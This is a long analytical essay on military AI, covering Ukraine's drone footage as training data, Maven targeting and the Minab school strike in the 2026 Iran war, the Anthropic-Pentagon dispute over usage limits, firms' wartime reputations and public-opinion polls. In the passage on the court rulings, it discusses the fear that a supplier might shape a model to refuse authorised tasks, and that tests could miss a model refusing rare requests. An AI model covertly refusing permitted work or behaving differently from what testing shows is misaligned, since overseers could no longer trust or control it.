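Many frames show only equipment, such as a gun under a net or a Shahed in flight, but others record killings. Ukraine's videos include attacks on soldiers, according to *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026), a New York Times report. An FPV drone films until it hits, so the last frames can show a man's face from a few metres away. Reconnaissance drones often stay overhead after a strike and film the wounded. Some soldiers surrender to drones, and those recordings show the moment when they stop being lawful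 targets and become prisoners.

Battlefield footage also shows civilians. *Shocking video surfaces of Ukrainian 'hunted' by alleged Russia 'drone safari'* (Nerozzi, 2026) describes a drone that followed a civilian in Kherson and exploded beside them at a farmers' market. Russian crews have hunted many people around Kherson this way, so Russia's own recordings presumably contain many such scenes. The civilians in Ukrainian footage are mostly Ukraine's own citizens, filmed by an army trying to defend them.

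None of these people agreed to become training material, and it is hard to see how anyone could have asked them. Villagers filmed from the air have no chance to negotiate, and a soldier about to be attacked would refuse. The same problem applies less strongly to the drone crews, who serve under orders and whose recordings preserve their skill and mistakes. Consent is therefore the wrong test for whether an army may film or learn from the film, but it matters more once the footage no longer serves the army's purpose. A Ukrainian who accepts that drones must film her street to protect it has not accepted that a delivery company in another country may train its AI on the footage. Herranz draws on the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's idea that a transfer can violate privacy even if the original recording was lawful, because the information has left the setting in which people had reason to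 expect it.

### The law in war, after it and abroad

During the war, the law of war has detailed rules on whether a crew may attack a person it films, but few on how the footage may be used. Prisoners have the clearest protection, because captors must shield them from public curiosity. The Fourth Geneva Convention gives similar protection to civilians in enemy hands, which leaves out Ukrainians filmed by their own army. Training a model on footage held on a closed platform hardly exposes a prisoner to the public. Selling the footage to approved customers comes closer, though the rule was written with crowds and newspapers in mind. Ukraine's derogation from the right to private life was also still in force in 2026.

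When martial law ends, the derogation will lose its justification and ordinary privacy law will apply in full. That will help people whom a recording identifies, but it will do much less for someone who appears only as a bright smudge on a thermal camera, because privacy laws generally protect only identifiable people. The EU's data protection regulation also doesn't cover the dead, so a man killed in a strike video loses his rights under it when he dies, though his family may have some under national rules.

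Once the data is abroad, the rules that apply depend on who holds it and why. The British and EU exemptions for military uses cover armies, and the United States has no general federal privacy law that could protect Ukrainians. But the AI Act applies if a police force in the EU uses the same system, and makers of high-risk civil products must account for where their training data came from and why it was first collected. A company that bought a model several steps removed from the front may not know either. European data protection authorities have also warned that a model is not anonymous merely because nobody can see the original records in it.

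Some recordings could also be evidence in court. Preparing video for training usually removes information an investigator would need to prove a war crime, because the video is cut into clips, compressed and stripped of times and places. Herranz proposes that a competent authority should first assess whether a recording could serve as evidence, and keep an untouched original before anyone makes a training copy. This would cost little compared with the labelling, and there seems to be no good military objection to it.

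### Whether better data makes safer weapons

The best argument for sharing is that armies will build these systems anyway, and poor data makes them worse. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, the investor Deborah Fairlamb says that American and European developers often have to use satellite images, terrain footage and mock targets, whereas Ukraine updates its pictures as the landscape and Russian equipment change. Kot and colleagues add that flight records from jammed drones show how a system fails when an enemy is trying to break it, which a laboratory can only imitate. They expect such data to make AI more reliable and perhaps easier for people to control. A model trained on many images of burnt-out lorries and farmers should be less likely to attack either.

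The second half of that sentence depends on someone having labelled the farmers. The ministry's published list of what its data covers includes infantry but has no category for civilians. The dataset may still contain civilians, and a good detector needs examples of them. Removing them from the frames would protect their privacy but make the software less safe, because it would have a harder time learning what a civilian looks like.

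Engineers can miss this problem even when they test honestly. Suppose 97 of every 100 people in the labelled frames are soldiers, which is plausible near trenches that most residents have fled. A model that labels every person "infantry" would be right 97 per cent of the time in tests on other frames from the same front, but only 3 per cent of the time in a town where three people in 100 are soldiers. Engineers know about this risk and can test for it, but only with pictures from somewhere else. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of military drones, told International Policy Digest that anyone training drones for such a complex battlefield would want very varied data. Two million hours of footage from one front may not provide that variety.

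The labels also reflect annotators' judgements. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed T-72 tanks, and so does India. A model trained to treat that shape as a target would need retraining before an Indian ally could safely use it. Errors are harder to notice in labels for people. An annotator may have labelled a man on a motorbike as infantry because, in that sector and that month, only soldiers still rode there. The label doesn't include that reason, so the model can't take it into account. Herranz suggests recording who made each judgement, how sure they were and whether anyone disputed it, which would at least let later users discard the doubtful ones.

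A buyer can correct much of this by adding pictures from the place where the model will be used. But most armies want Ukraine's data because they have no recent war footage of their own, and they may not get local pictures until the first weeks of a war.

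## The Iran war of 2026 and the dispute over suppliers' limits

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military found and struck targets with the help of Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that Palantir had built for the Pentagon. The system reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The day before the attack, President Donald Trump had ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not lift two limits on the military's use of them. That dispute had begun the previous autumn, months before the war.

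### From the Google protest to Palantir

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not watch all the video that drones were recording over Iraq and Syria. Software would mark vehicles, buildings and people in the frames. Google supplied some of the image recognition, and when its staff found out in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a protest letter and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

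The project continued after the protest led to a change of supplier. Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Army gave it a contract for Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million. In February 2024 a Central Command official told Bloomberg that the software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. CSIS reports that in March 2026, during the Iran war, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. Google had already dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

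### What Maven does in a strike

Like Palantir's software in Ukraine, Maven puts data from many sources on one map and suggests ways to attack. Image recognition software draws boxes around objects that may be military, and an analyst accepts or rejects each one. An officer can turn an accepted object into a proposed target with coordinates. The software then passes the proposal to the people who must check and approve it, a job that staffs used to do with slides, spreadsheets and chat messages. After a commander approves the strike and a unit fires, analysts look at new pictures to see what was hit.

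Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's image recognition was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

A language model such as Claude can search years of reports, summarise what they contain about a building, draft the case for striking it and answer an officer's questions. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of Iranian targets, with coordinates and an order of importance. A language model's summary of old reports may be fluent but give no hint of their age, though an officer could ask the model to flag every source older than a year.

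### The school in Minab

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The average of one every 86 seconds doesn't show how long officers spent on each target, because planners had probably prepared many of them long before, and several people can check different targets at once. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would occupy 84 officers for one twelve-hour shift, and the American military could certainly provide that many.

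On that first day two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation in a newsletter hostile to the administration. Trump publicly blamed Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

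The newsletter's headline makes a stronger claim than its text. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite pictures, flawed intelligence, too much reliance on AI and staff cuts at the office that works to prevent civilian deaths had all contributed to the strike on the school. Officials also described ignored warnings, according to Newsweek. The New York Times had reported in March that the school building was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and that the coordinates came from old intelligence data.

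Old data can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building and the databases used to check targets were out of date. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, but "recommended" could mean that the software picked out the building itself or passed on an entry a person had made years earlier. In the second case the main fault lies with whoever kept the records and whoever relied on the software instead of looking at a recent picture. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

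Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). His uncertainty is believable, because Anthropic cannot see what the military types into Claude. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, also thinks that a person made the final call (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), but he had no role in the strike, so this is only an informed opinion. Israel's army also said, about Gaza, that a human makes the final decision. Even if Palantir, Amodei and Petraeus are all right, the important question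 is still what the person looked at before approving the strike.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that the Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, so the public knows the review's conclusions only through officials who spoke to reporters. Some of those officials may have had reason to blame the software, the staff cuts or each other.

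### What Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

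In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. A promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance, because American agencies can lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could combine into a profile of almost everyone.

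The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that suppliers should not add rules of their own. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, since nobody should have to call a supplier in the middle of an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

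On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling the company a danger to national security with claiming that its product is essential to it.

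Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave those that depended on them, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth also barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

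### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. That left distrust of the company as the only ground for the measures, and Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment.

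On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

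The two rulings rest on different laws, so both could stand, but they differ on how much the government must show. Lin's findings rebut the fear that Anthropic might sabotage a model already in use, but they are weaker against Katsas's concern about how the company might train the next one. The Pentagon's tests could miss a model that refuses some rare request. But that is true of every supplier's models, and Anthropic stood out because it had stated its objections openly. If that is enough for a designation, other suppliers have a strong reason to keep their objections to themselves.

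On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in mid-November. Neither court had to decide whether the two limits were wise, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

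### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to "all lawful use" in February. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It published part of the contract, which accepts all lawful purposes but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The Information reported that Google accepted "any lawful" government purpose for secret work in April 2026, eight years after its staff had protested against Maven.

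OpenAI's limit largely repeats the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic's applied regardless of what those rules allowed. OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so loosening them later would not expand what the Pentagon may do with its models. It is unclear how OpenAI would find out about a breach or enforce the contract, but Anthropic would have had the same trouble, since Lin found that its limits were also purely contractual.

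### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

OpenAI's clause relies mainly on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban autonomous weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify which levels are appropriate.

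Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check such things as testing, safeguards and compliance with the law of war. Weapons that only attack targets a person has chosen are exempt from this senior review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. That waiver is the closest thing in American policy to a wartime exemption. No public record shows that the Pentagon used it for the Iran war.

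The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons. Because the directive is Pentagon policy, an administration can rewrite it without asking Congress.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December. Meanwhile, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, and a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it.

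CSIS wants the new text to cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles themselves. A more cautious proposal in Just Security would tighten the existing definitions instead of overhauling them. Even the CSIS version would cover targeting software only when no person has to approve each strike, so it would probably exclude Maven, where the military says a person still does.

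### Congress

In July 2026 lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings on the school strike in Minab (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them four months later.

The bill closest to the Anthropic dispute is the AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in March. It would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without a person's authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions would turn Anthropic's contract terms into law for every supplier. Law is a better place for these limits than a contract, because elected legislators would have chosen them and the Pentagon could not escape them by changing supplier. But a bill from the minority party had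 little chance of passing unless the majority added it to the annual defence act.

Congress had passed weaker measures before the war. They require the Pentagon to tell legislators about changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These laws help legislators notice if the Pentagon loosens its rules, but do not prevent it from doing so.

### What the war changed

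Most of the loosening of limits on military AI came before the war. The Pentagon demanded in the autumn of 2025 that suppliers allow "all lawful uses" of their AI, and made this general policy in January 2026. In late 2025 it also set up a group to expand its use of autonomous weapons. The group's budget was $225 million, and the request for 2027 was about $54 billion. The Iran war may have contributed to that increase, but CSIS's case for autonomy draws mostly on Ukraine and Russia. Its one argument from the Iran war is that rescuing the two crew members of an F-15E lost over Iran on 2 April took 155 aircraft.

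The war's clearest effect was on the courts. On 8 April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the ban on Anthropic while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order was temporary, and Lin, who heard much the same security argument during the same war, was not persuaded. Still, the judges cited a war as a reason to leave a contested decision about military AI in place.

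Anthropic kept its two limits and the Pentagon kept rejecting them, while the lawsuits put emails, contract terms and internal memos on the public record. Neither limit would have protected the school in Minab, because the victims were not Americans under surveillance and, if a person approved the strike, it was not fully autonomous. A rule requiring someone to check a recent picture of each building before approving a strike could have saved them, but no supplier or court in this dispute had proposed one, and no bill contained one.

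## Whether war service restored companies' standing and won public acceptance

A company's standing depends on who is judging it. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's trust in February 2026 and won a federal judge's support within weeks. Regulators, government buyers, investors and the public look at different things, so a war record that impresses a defence ministry may not matter to a privacy regulator.

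### Clearview and the regulators

Clearview AI is a good test case because regulators in several countries already opposed it before the war. It then helped Ukraine identify the dead and trace abducted children for free, which many people admired. If this work had improved the company's standing with regulators, their decisions after March 2022 should have been milder.

| Date | Who | What happened |
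|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Italy's privacy regulator | Fine of €20 million and an order to delete Italians' data |
| May 2022 | Britain's Information Commissioner | Fine of £7.5 million and an order to delete |
| May 2022 | American Civil Liberties Union, in Illinois | Settlement: no sales of the face database to most private American companies, and none to Illinois police for five years |
| July 2022 | Greece's regulator | Fine of €20 million |
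| October 2022 | France's regulator | Fine of €20 million, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for not complying |
| October 2023 | British tribunal | Ruling that the British regulator had no jurisdiction |
| September 2024 | Dutch regulator | Fine of €30.5 million |
| March 2025 | US federal judge | Approval of a settlement giving the people in the database a stake in the company |
| September 2025 | US immigration enforcement | Contract worth $3.75 million |
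| October 2025 | British Upper Tribunal | Reversal of the 2023 ruling |
| July 2026 | US appeals court | Settlement of 2025 set aside |
| October 2026 | Court of Appeal in London | Hearing of Clearview's appeal |

Some of the early fines came from cases that began before the war. Italy's regulator had reached its decision before the invasion, and the complaints behind the Greek and French fines dated from 2021. But the Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine two and a half years into the war. Only Britain's commissioner reduced a planned penalty, from the £17 million proposed in November 2021 to £7.5 million. The commissioner attributed the cut to the company's representations, and no public evidence connects it to the war.

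The four EU fines total €90.5 million, excluding the French supplement. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them, and EU regulators have little to seize because the company has no offices there. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

In Britain, Clearview argued that privacy law did not cover its activities because it served foreign police and security agencies, whose own work that law does not govern. In 2023 a tribunal accepted that the law's territorial reach extended to the American company's activities, but held that they fell outside the kinds of data use the law covers, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW in *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Had that ruling stood, a private company could have escaped the law by selling only to foreign governments such as Ukraine's.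 The Upper Tribunal rejected the argument in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on the fine, according to the regulator's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025).

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days in October 2026. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, argued that companies cannot claim the protection governments enjoy. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the charity also argued that the appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whoever its customers are. Clearview denies monitoring anyone and, Burt reports, has warned that a deletion order could end its business.

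### Clearview's American money

In the United States, people whose faces Clearview had copied sued for damages. The company offered them a 23 per cent stake, which would pay out if Clearview went public or was sold (Biometric Update, *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*). The stake was worth about $52 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million. According to Wainer's *Take It at Face Value*, the judge approved the deal over the objections of state attorneys general. The states complained that it let Clearview keep using the faces, and asked for at least a way for everyone to opt out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025).

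At the appeal hearing in January 2026, the judges pressed the objectors on the risk that Clearview would go bankrupt and pay nothing, according to Bott's *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal* (2026). In July they set the deal aside over procedural problems but saw nothing inherently wrong with the stake or the lack of a ban, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a summary by the bar association ISBA. The judges think Clearview might go bankrupt, so its wartime fame has not made it financially secure. Its value did rise by about 70 per cent in the two and a half years after the summer of 2021, when investors valued it at $130 million, and the war in Ukraine may be part of the reason.

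Government agencies were more willing to buy. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports migrants, signed the $3.75 million contract to identify abused children and people who assault its officers. Customs and Border Protection followed in February 2026 with a one-year deal worth $225,000. The Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*).

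These contracts seem to have resulted much more from American immigration policy than from the war. ICE had already bought Clearview licences in 2020. It placed its largest known order with the company two months after Congress gave the agency about $75 billion, and Clearview was only one of its purchases. Cushing and Masnick, on the technology site Techdirt, describe a leaked list of dozens of surveillance tools available to ICE staff. In early 2025 Forbes reported that Clearview was still losing money and had struggled to win large federal contracts. Its new co-chief executive, Hal Lambert, a Republican fundraiser, told the magazine that the company hoped to grow faster under Trump. If Clearview's work in Ukraine had impressed federal buyers, the large orders should have come between 2022 and 2024, when that work was recent.

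Clearview tried to benefit from its Ukrainian work, which it advertised on its website. Its clearest gain may have been technical. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, told Bergengruen that Ukrainian engineers had "definitely made our product a lot better".

### Palantir and its British partners

Palantir began repairing its reputation before the war. According to Bergengruen, it was pursuing commercial customers and wanted to stop being known as a shadowy data miner for spies, so it publicised its work for the UN's World Food Programme and on COVID-19 vaccines. Giving Ukraine its software for free fitted that campaign. Josh Harris, a Palantir vice president, told her, "People often have preconceived notions about Palantir, but our products work."

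The British government accepted the argument. *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, which it published on 18 September 2025, announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI "already tested in Ukraine" for military planning and targeting. Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, create up to 350 jobs and make London its European defence headquarters. The partners would look for defence work for Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years. The £750 million was an estimate of possible business rather than a contract, although Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, spoke of "up to £750m invested" in technology "honed on the battlefield in Ukraine".

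The announcement is good evidence that a war record helps a sale, because the buyer publicly gave it as a reason. It is weaker evidence that war service restored Palantir's standing, because Britain had never shunned the company. The defence ministry had signed a £75 million agreement with Palantir in 2022, and in November 2023 the health service chose it to run a data platform worth up to £330 million, where targeting experience is irrelevant. The announcement also gave no results from the tests in Ukraine.

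Palantir won more military business in 2025. NATO bought a version of Maven that spring, and in August the US Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In December the British ministry awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without competition. But in April the company had also taken a $30 million ICE contract for software to track migrants, the kind of work Amnesty International had criticized, which made its reputation for surveillance hard to shed.

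Palantir's work in Ukraine did not resolve some of its critics' concerns. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, has called the company an unacceptable partner for the health service. Swiss army staff recommended looking for alternatives because American authorities might gain access to the data, a risk that does not depend on how well the software performed in Ukraine.

Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, sold its Palantir shares in 2024 because of the company's work for Israel. The work deterred few other investors, and the share price rose from about $6 at the end of 2022 to more than $150 by September 2025. Most of that rise came after Palantir launched a product for using language models in April 2023 and American companies started buying it. The war probably helped, but general enthusiasm for AI is a much better explanation for an increase that large.

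### Israeli arms makers

Israeli companies have long sold weapons as combat-proven. According to Israel's defence ministry, the contracts they signed with foreign buyers were worth a record $11.4 billion in 2021, and set new records of $12.5 billion in 2022, $13.1 billion in 2023 and $14.8 billion in 2024, the first full year of the Gaza war. The defence minister, Israel Katz, credited the 2024 figure to the army's successes against Hamas, Hezbollah, Iran and the Houthis in Yemen.

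Katz was probably partly right. Nearly half the 2024 total was for missiles, rockets and air defence, and buyers had watched Israeli interceptors stop Iranian missiles that year. But over half the sales went to European countries, which were rearming because of Russia. The best-known deal of the period was Germany's purchase of the Arrow 3 missile defence system for about $3.5 billion, which Germany committed to days before Hamas attacked. Exports had also grown by about a third in 2021, faster than in any of the next three years. These sales are weak evidence about contested AI, since the army built Lavender and Gospel for itself, and an interceptor aimed at a missile raises few of the same objections.

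Corsight, whose face recognition the Israeli army used in Gaza, is a more relevant case. Its customers include Essex Police in England, which in 2024 began regularly scanning crowds with its software, supplied through the British company Digital Barriers. The force's assessment of the system relied on a claim, disputed by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that the software had shown very little bias in laboratory tests. In early 2026 Essex paused the cameras after a study found racial bias. The software's use in Gaza apparently had no effect on whether Essex used it.

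Other Israeli companies did lose business over Gaza. The Japanese trading house Itochu ended its cooperation with Elbit Systems, Israel's largest private arms maker, in February 2024. In 2025 Spain cancelled orders for anti-tank missiles worth about €285 million and for rocket launchers worth almost €700 million, both based on Israeli designs. Together the orders equalled roughly 8 per cent of Israel's arms exports in 2024. Spain's government objected to how Israel was fighting rather than to how the weapons performed, so their use in combat counted against them.

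### Products that failed at the front

Skydio, a Californian company whose drones steer themselves around obstacles, sent hundreds of them to Ukraine early in the war, but they could not withstand Russian jamming. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the model had not done well at the front and that American drones in general had a poor reputation there. Skydio then built a new model that can change radio frequency when jammed.

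Anduril, a larger American start-up, had similar trouble. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that soldiers of Ukraine's security service had stopped using its Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that such failures are a normal part of developing weapons, which is a more reasonable answer for a trial than for a drone that crews were relying on. Even after the soldiers stopped using the Altius, a seller could truthfully have advertised it as "Tested in Ukraine." In June 2025, about a year after they stopped, investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion.

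The battlefield performance of the HX-2, Europe's best-known AI attack drone, is in dispute. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that a German defence ministry presentation described front-line problems with the drone, including failed launches, and that Ukraine was not asking for more. Helsing, the German company that makes it, disputed the account. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee still approved an order for HX-2 drones worth about €270 million. Germany was paying for Ukraine's drones, so it was better placed than most buyers to learn how they had performed. Either the problems were smaller than reported, or Germany thought Helsing could fix them and wanted a European supplier anyway.

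### What the public thinks

Before 2022, majorities in most of the countries surveyed opposed weapons that choose their own targets. Opposition across 26 countries was 61 per cent in December 2018, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019). Majorities opposed them even in Russia, Britain and the United States, but not in India, Israel, Brazil or Japan. Two years later, Ipsos polled nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, and three-quarters of those with a firm opinion were opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban, but Ipsos is an independent polling company.

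Two American polls allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after AI became prominent in war. In 2018 researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, found 30 per cent of adult internet users in favour of developing AI for warfare and 39 per cent against. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults about AI-enabled weapons, and 39 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent against, as reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support rose by nine points, but so did opposition, because fewer people were undecided. Among people with an opinion, support was

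30 / (30 + 39) = 43 per cent in 2018,

39 / (39 + 48) = 45 per cent in 2025.

The polls used different wording and samples, so a two-point gap between them means very little. By the later poll, Americans had seen AI used in Ukraine for three years and in Gaza for eighteen months. If those wars had made them more accepting of it, the gap should have been wider.

Foreign competition has a much clearer effect on support. When the two polls asked what the United States should do if other countries were developing such weapons, support rose by 15 points in 2018, to 45 per cent, and by 14 points in 2025, to 53 per cent. Officials could already point to foreign competition before the invasion of Ukraine, and the argument seems to have worked about as well then.

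Experiments that give different information to randomly chosen groups are better evidence than follow-up questions, which can encourage people to reconsider their answers. In a survey of 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?*, support for lethal autonomous weapons was higher among people told that rivals or allies were already developing them. This information did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI in war. People can apparently want their own country to have the weapons and also want a treaty on them.

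Researchers have argued over what such experiments measure. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran an early one and found that opposition depended heavily on context. In a lecture reported in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* (The Colgate Maroon-News), he said that moral qualms went away once people heard that adversaries were "developing and deploying" the technology. Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found wide opposition, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had given respondents military reasons to accept the weapons but no moral concerns or unwanted side effects to weigh against them. Horowitz defended the study in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Carpenter's criticism seems right if the aim is to learn what people believe on reflection. But governments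 at war also tend to stress military need and leave out the side effects, so the experiment may imitate wartime politics fairly well.

War also produces news of mistakes. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Respondents reacted to this information in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. A weapon's public failures may therefore affect its acceptance more than the kind of enemy it is used against.

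The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That last use had the least support in every country, but its average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.

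People's general opinion of AI was the best predictor of their answers. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, or about 2.7 points from one end of the scale to the other. Each extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more support, or about one point from end to end. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions hardly affected the overall score, though it lowered support for the fully autonomous system. Concern about AI's risks went with slightly more support, perhaps because people who think a technology is dangerous do not want only their enemies to have it.

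The war in Ukraine may have influenced the answers about Russia. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI more, but the difference between the most and least trusting was small, about 0.3 points. This difference reflects fear of an enemy, and the survey does not show that the technology's performance impressed anyone.

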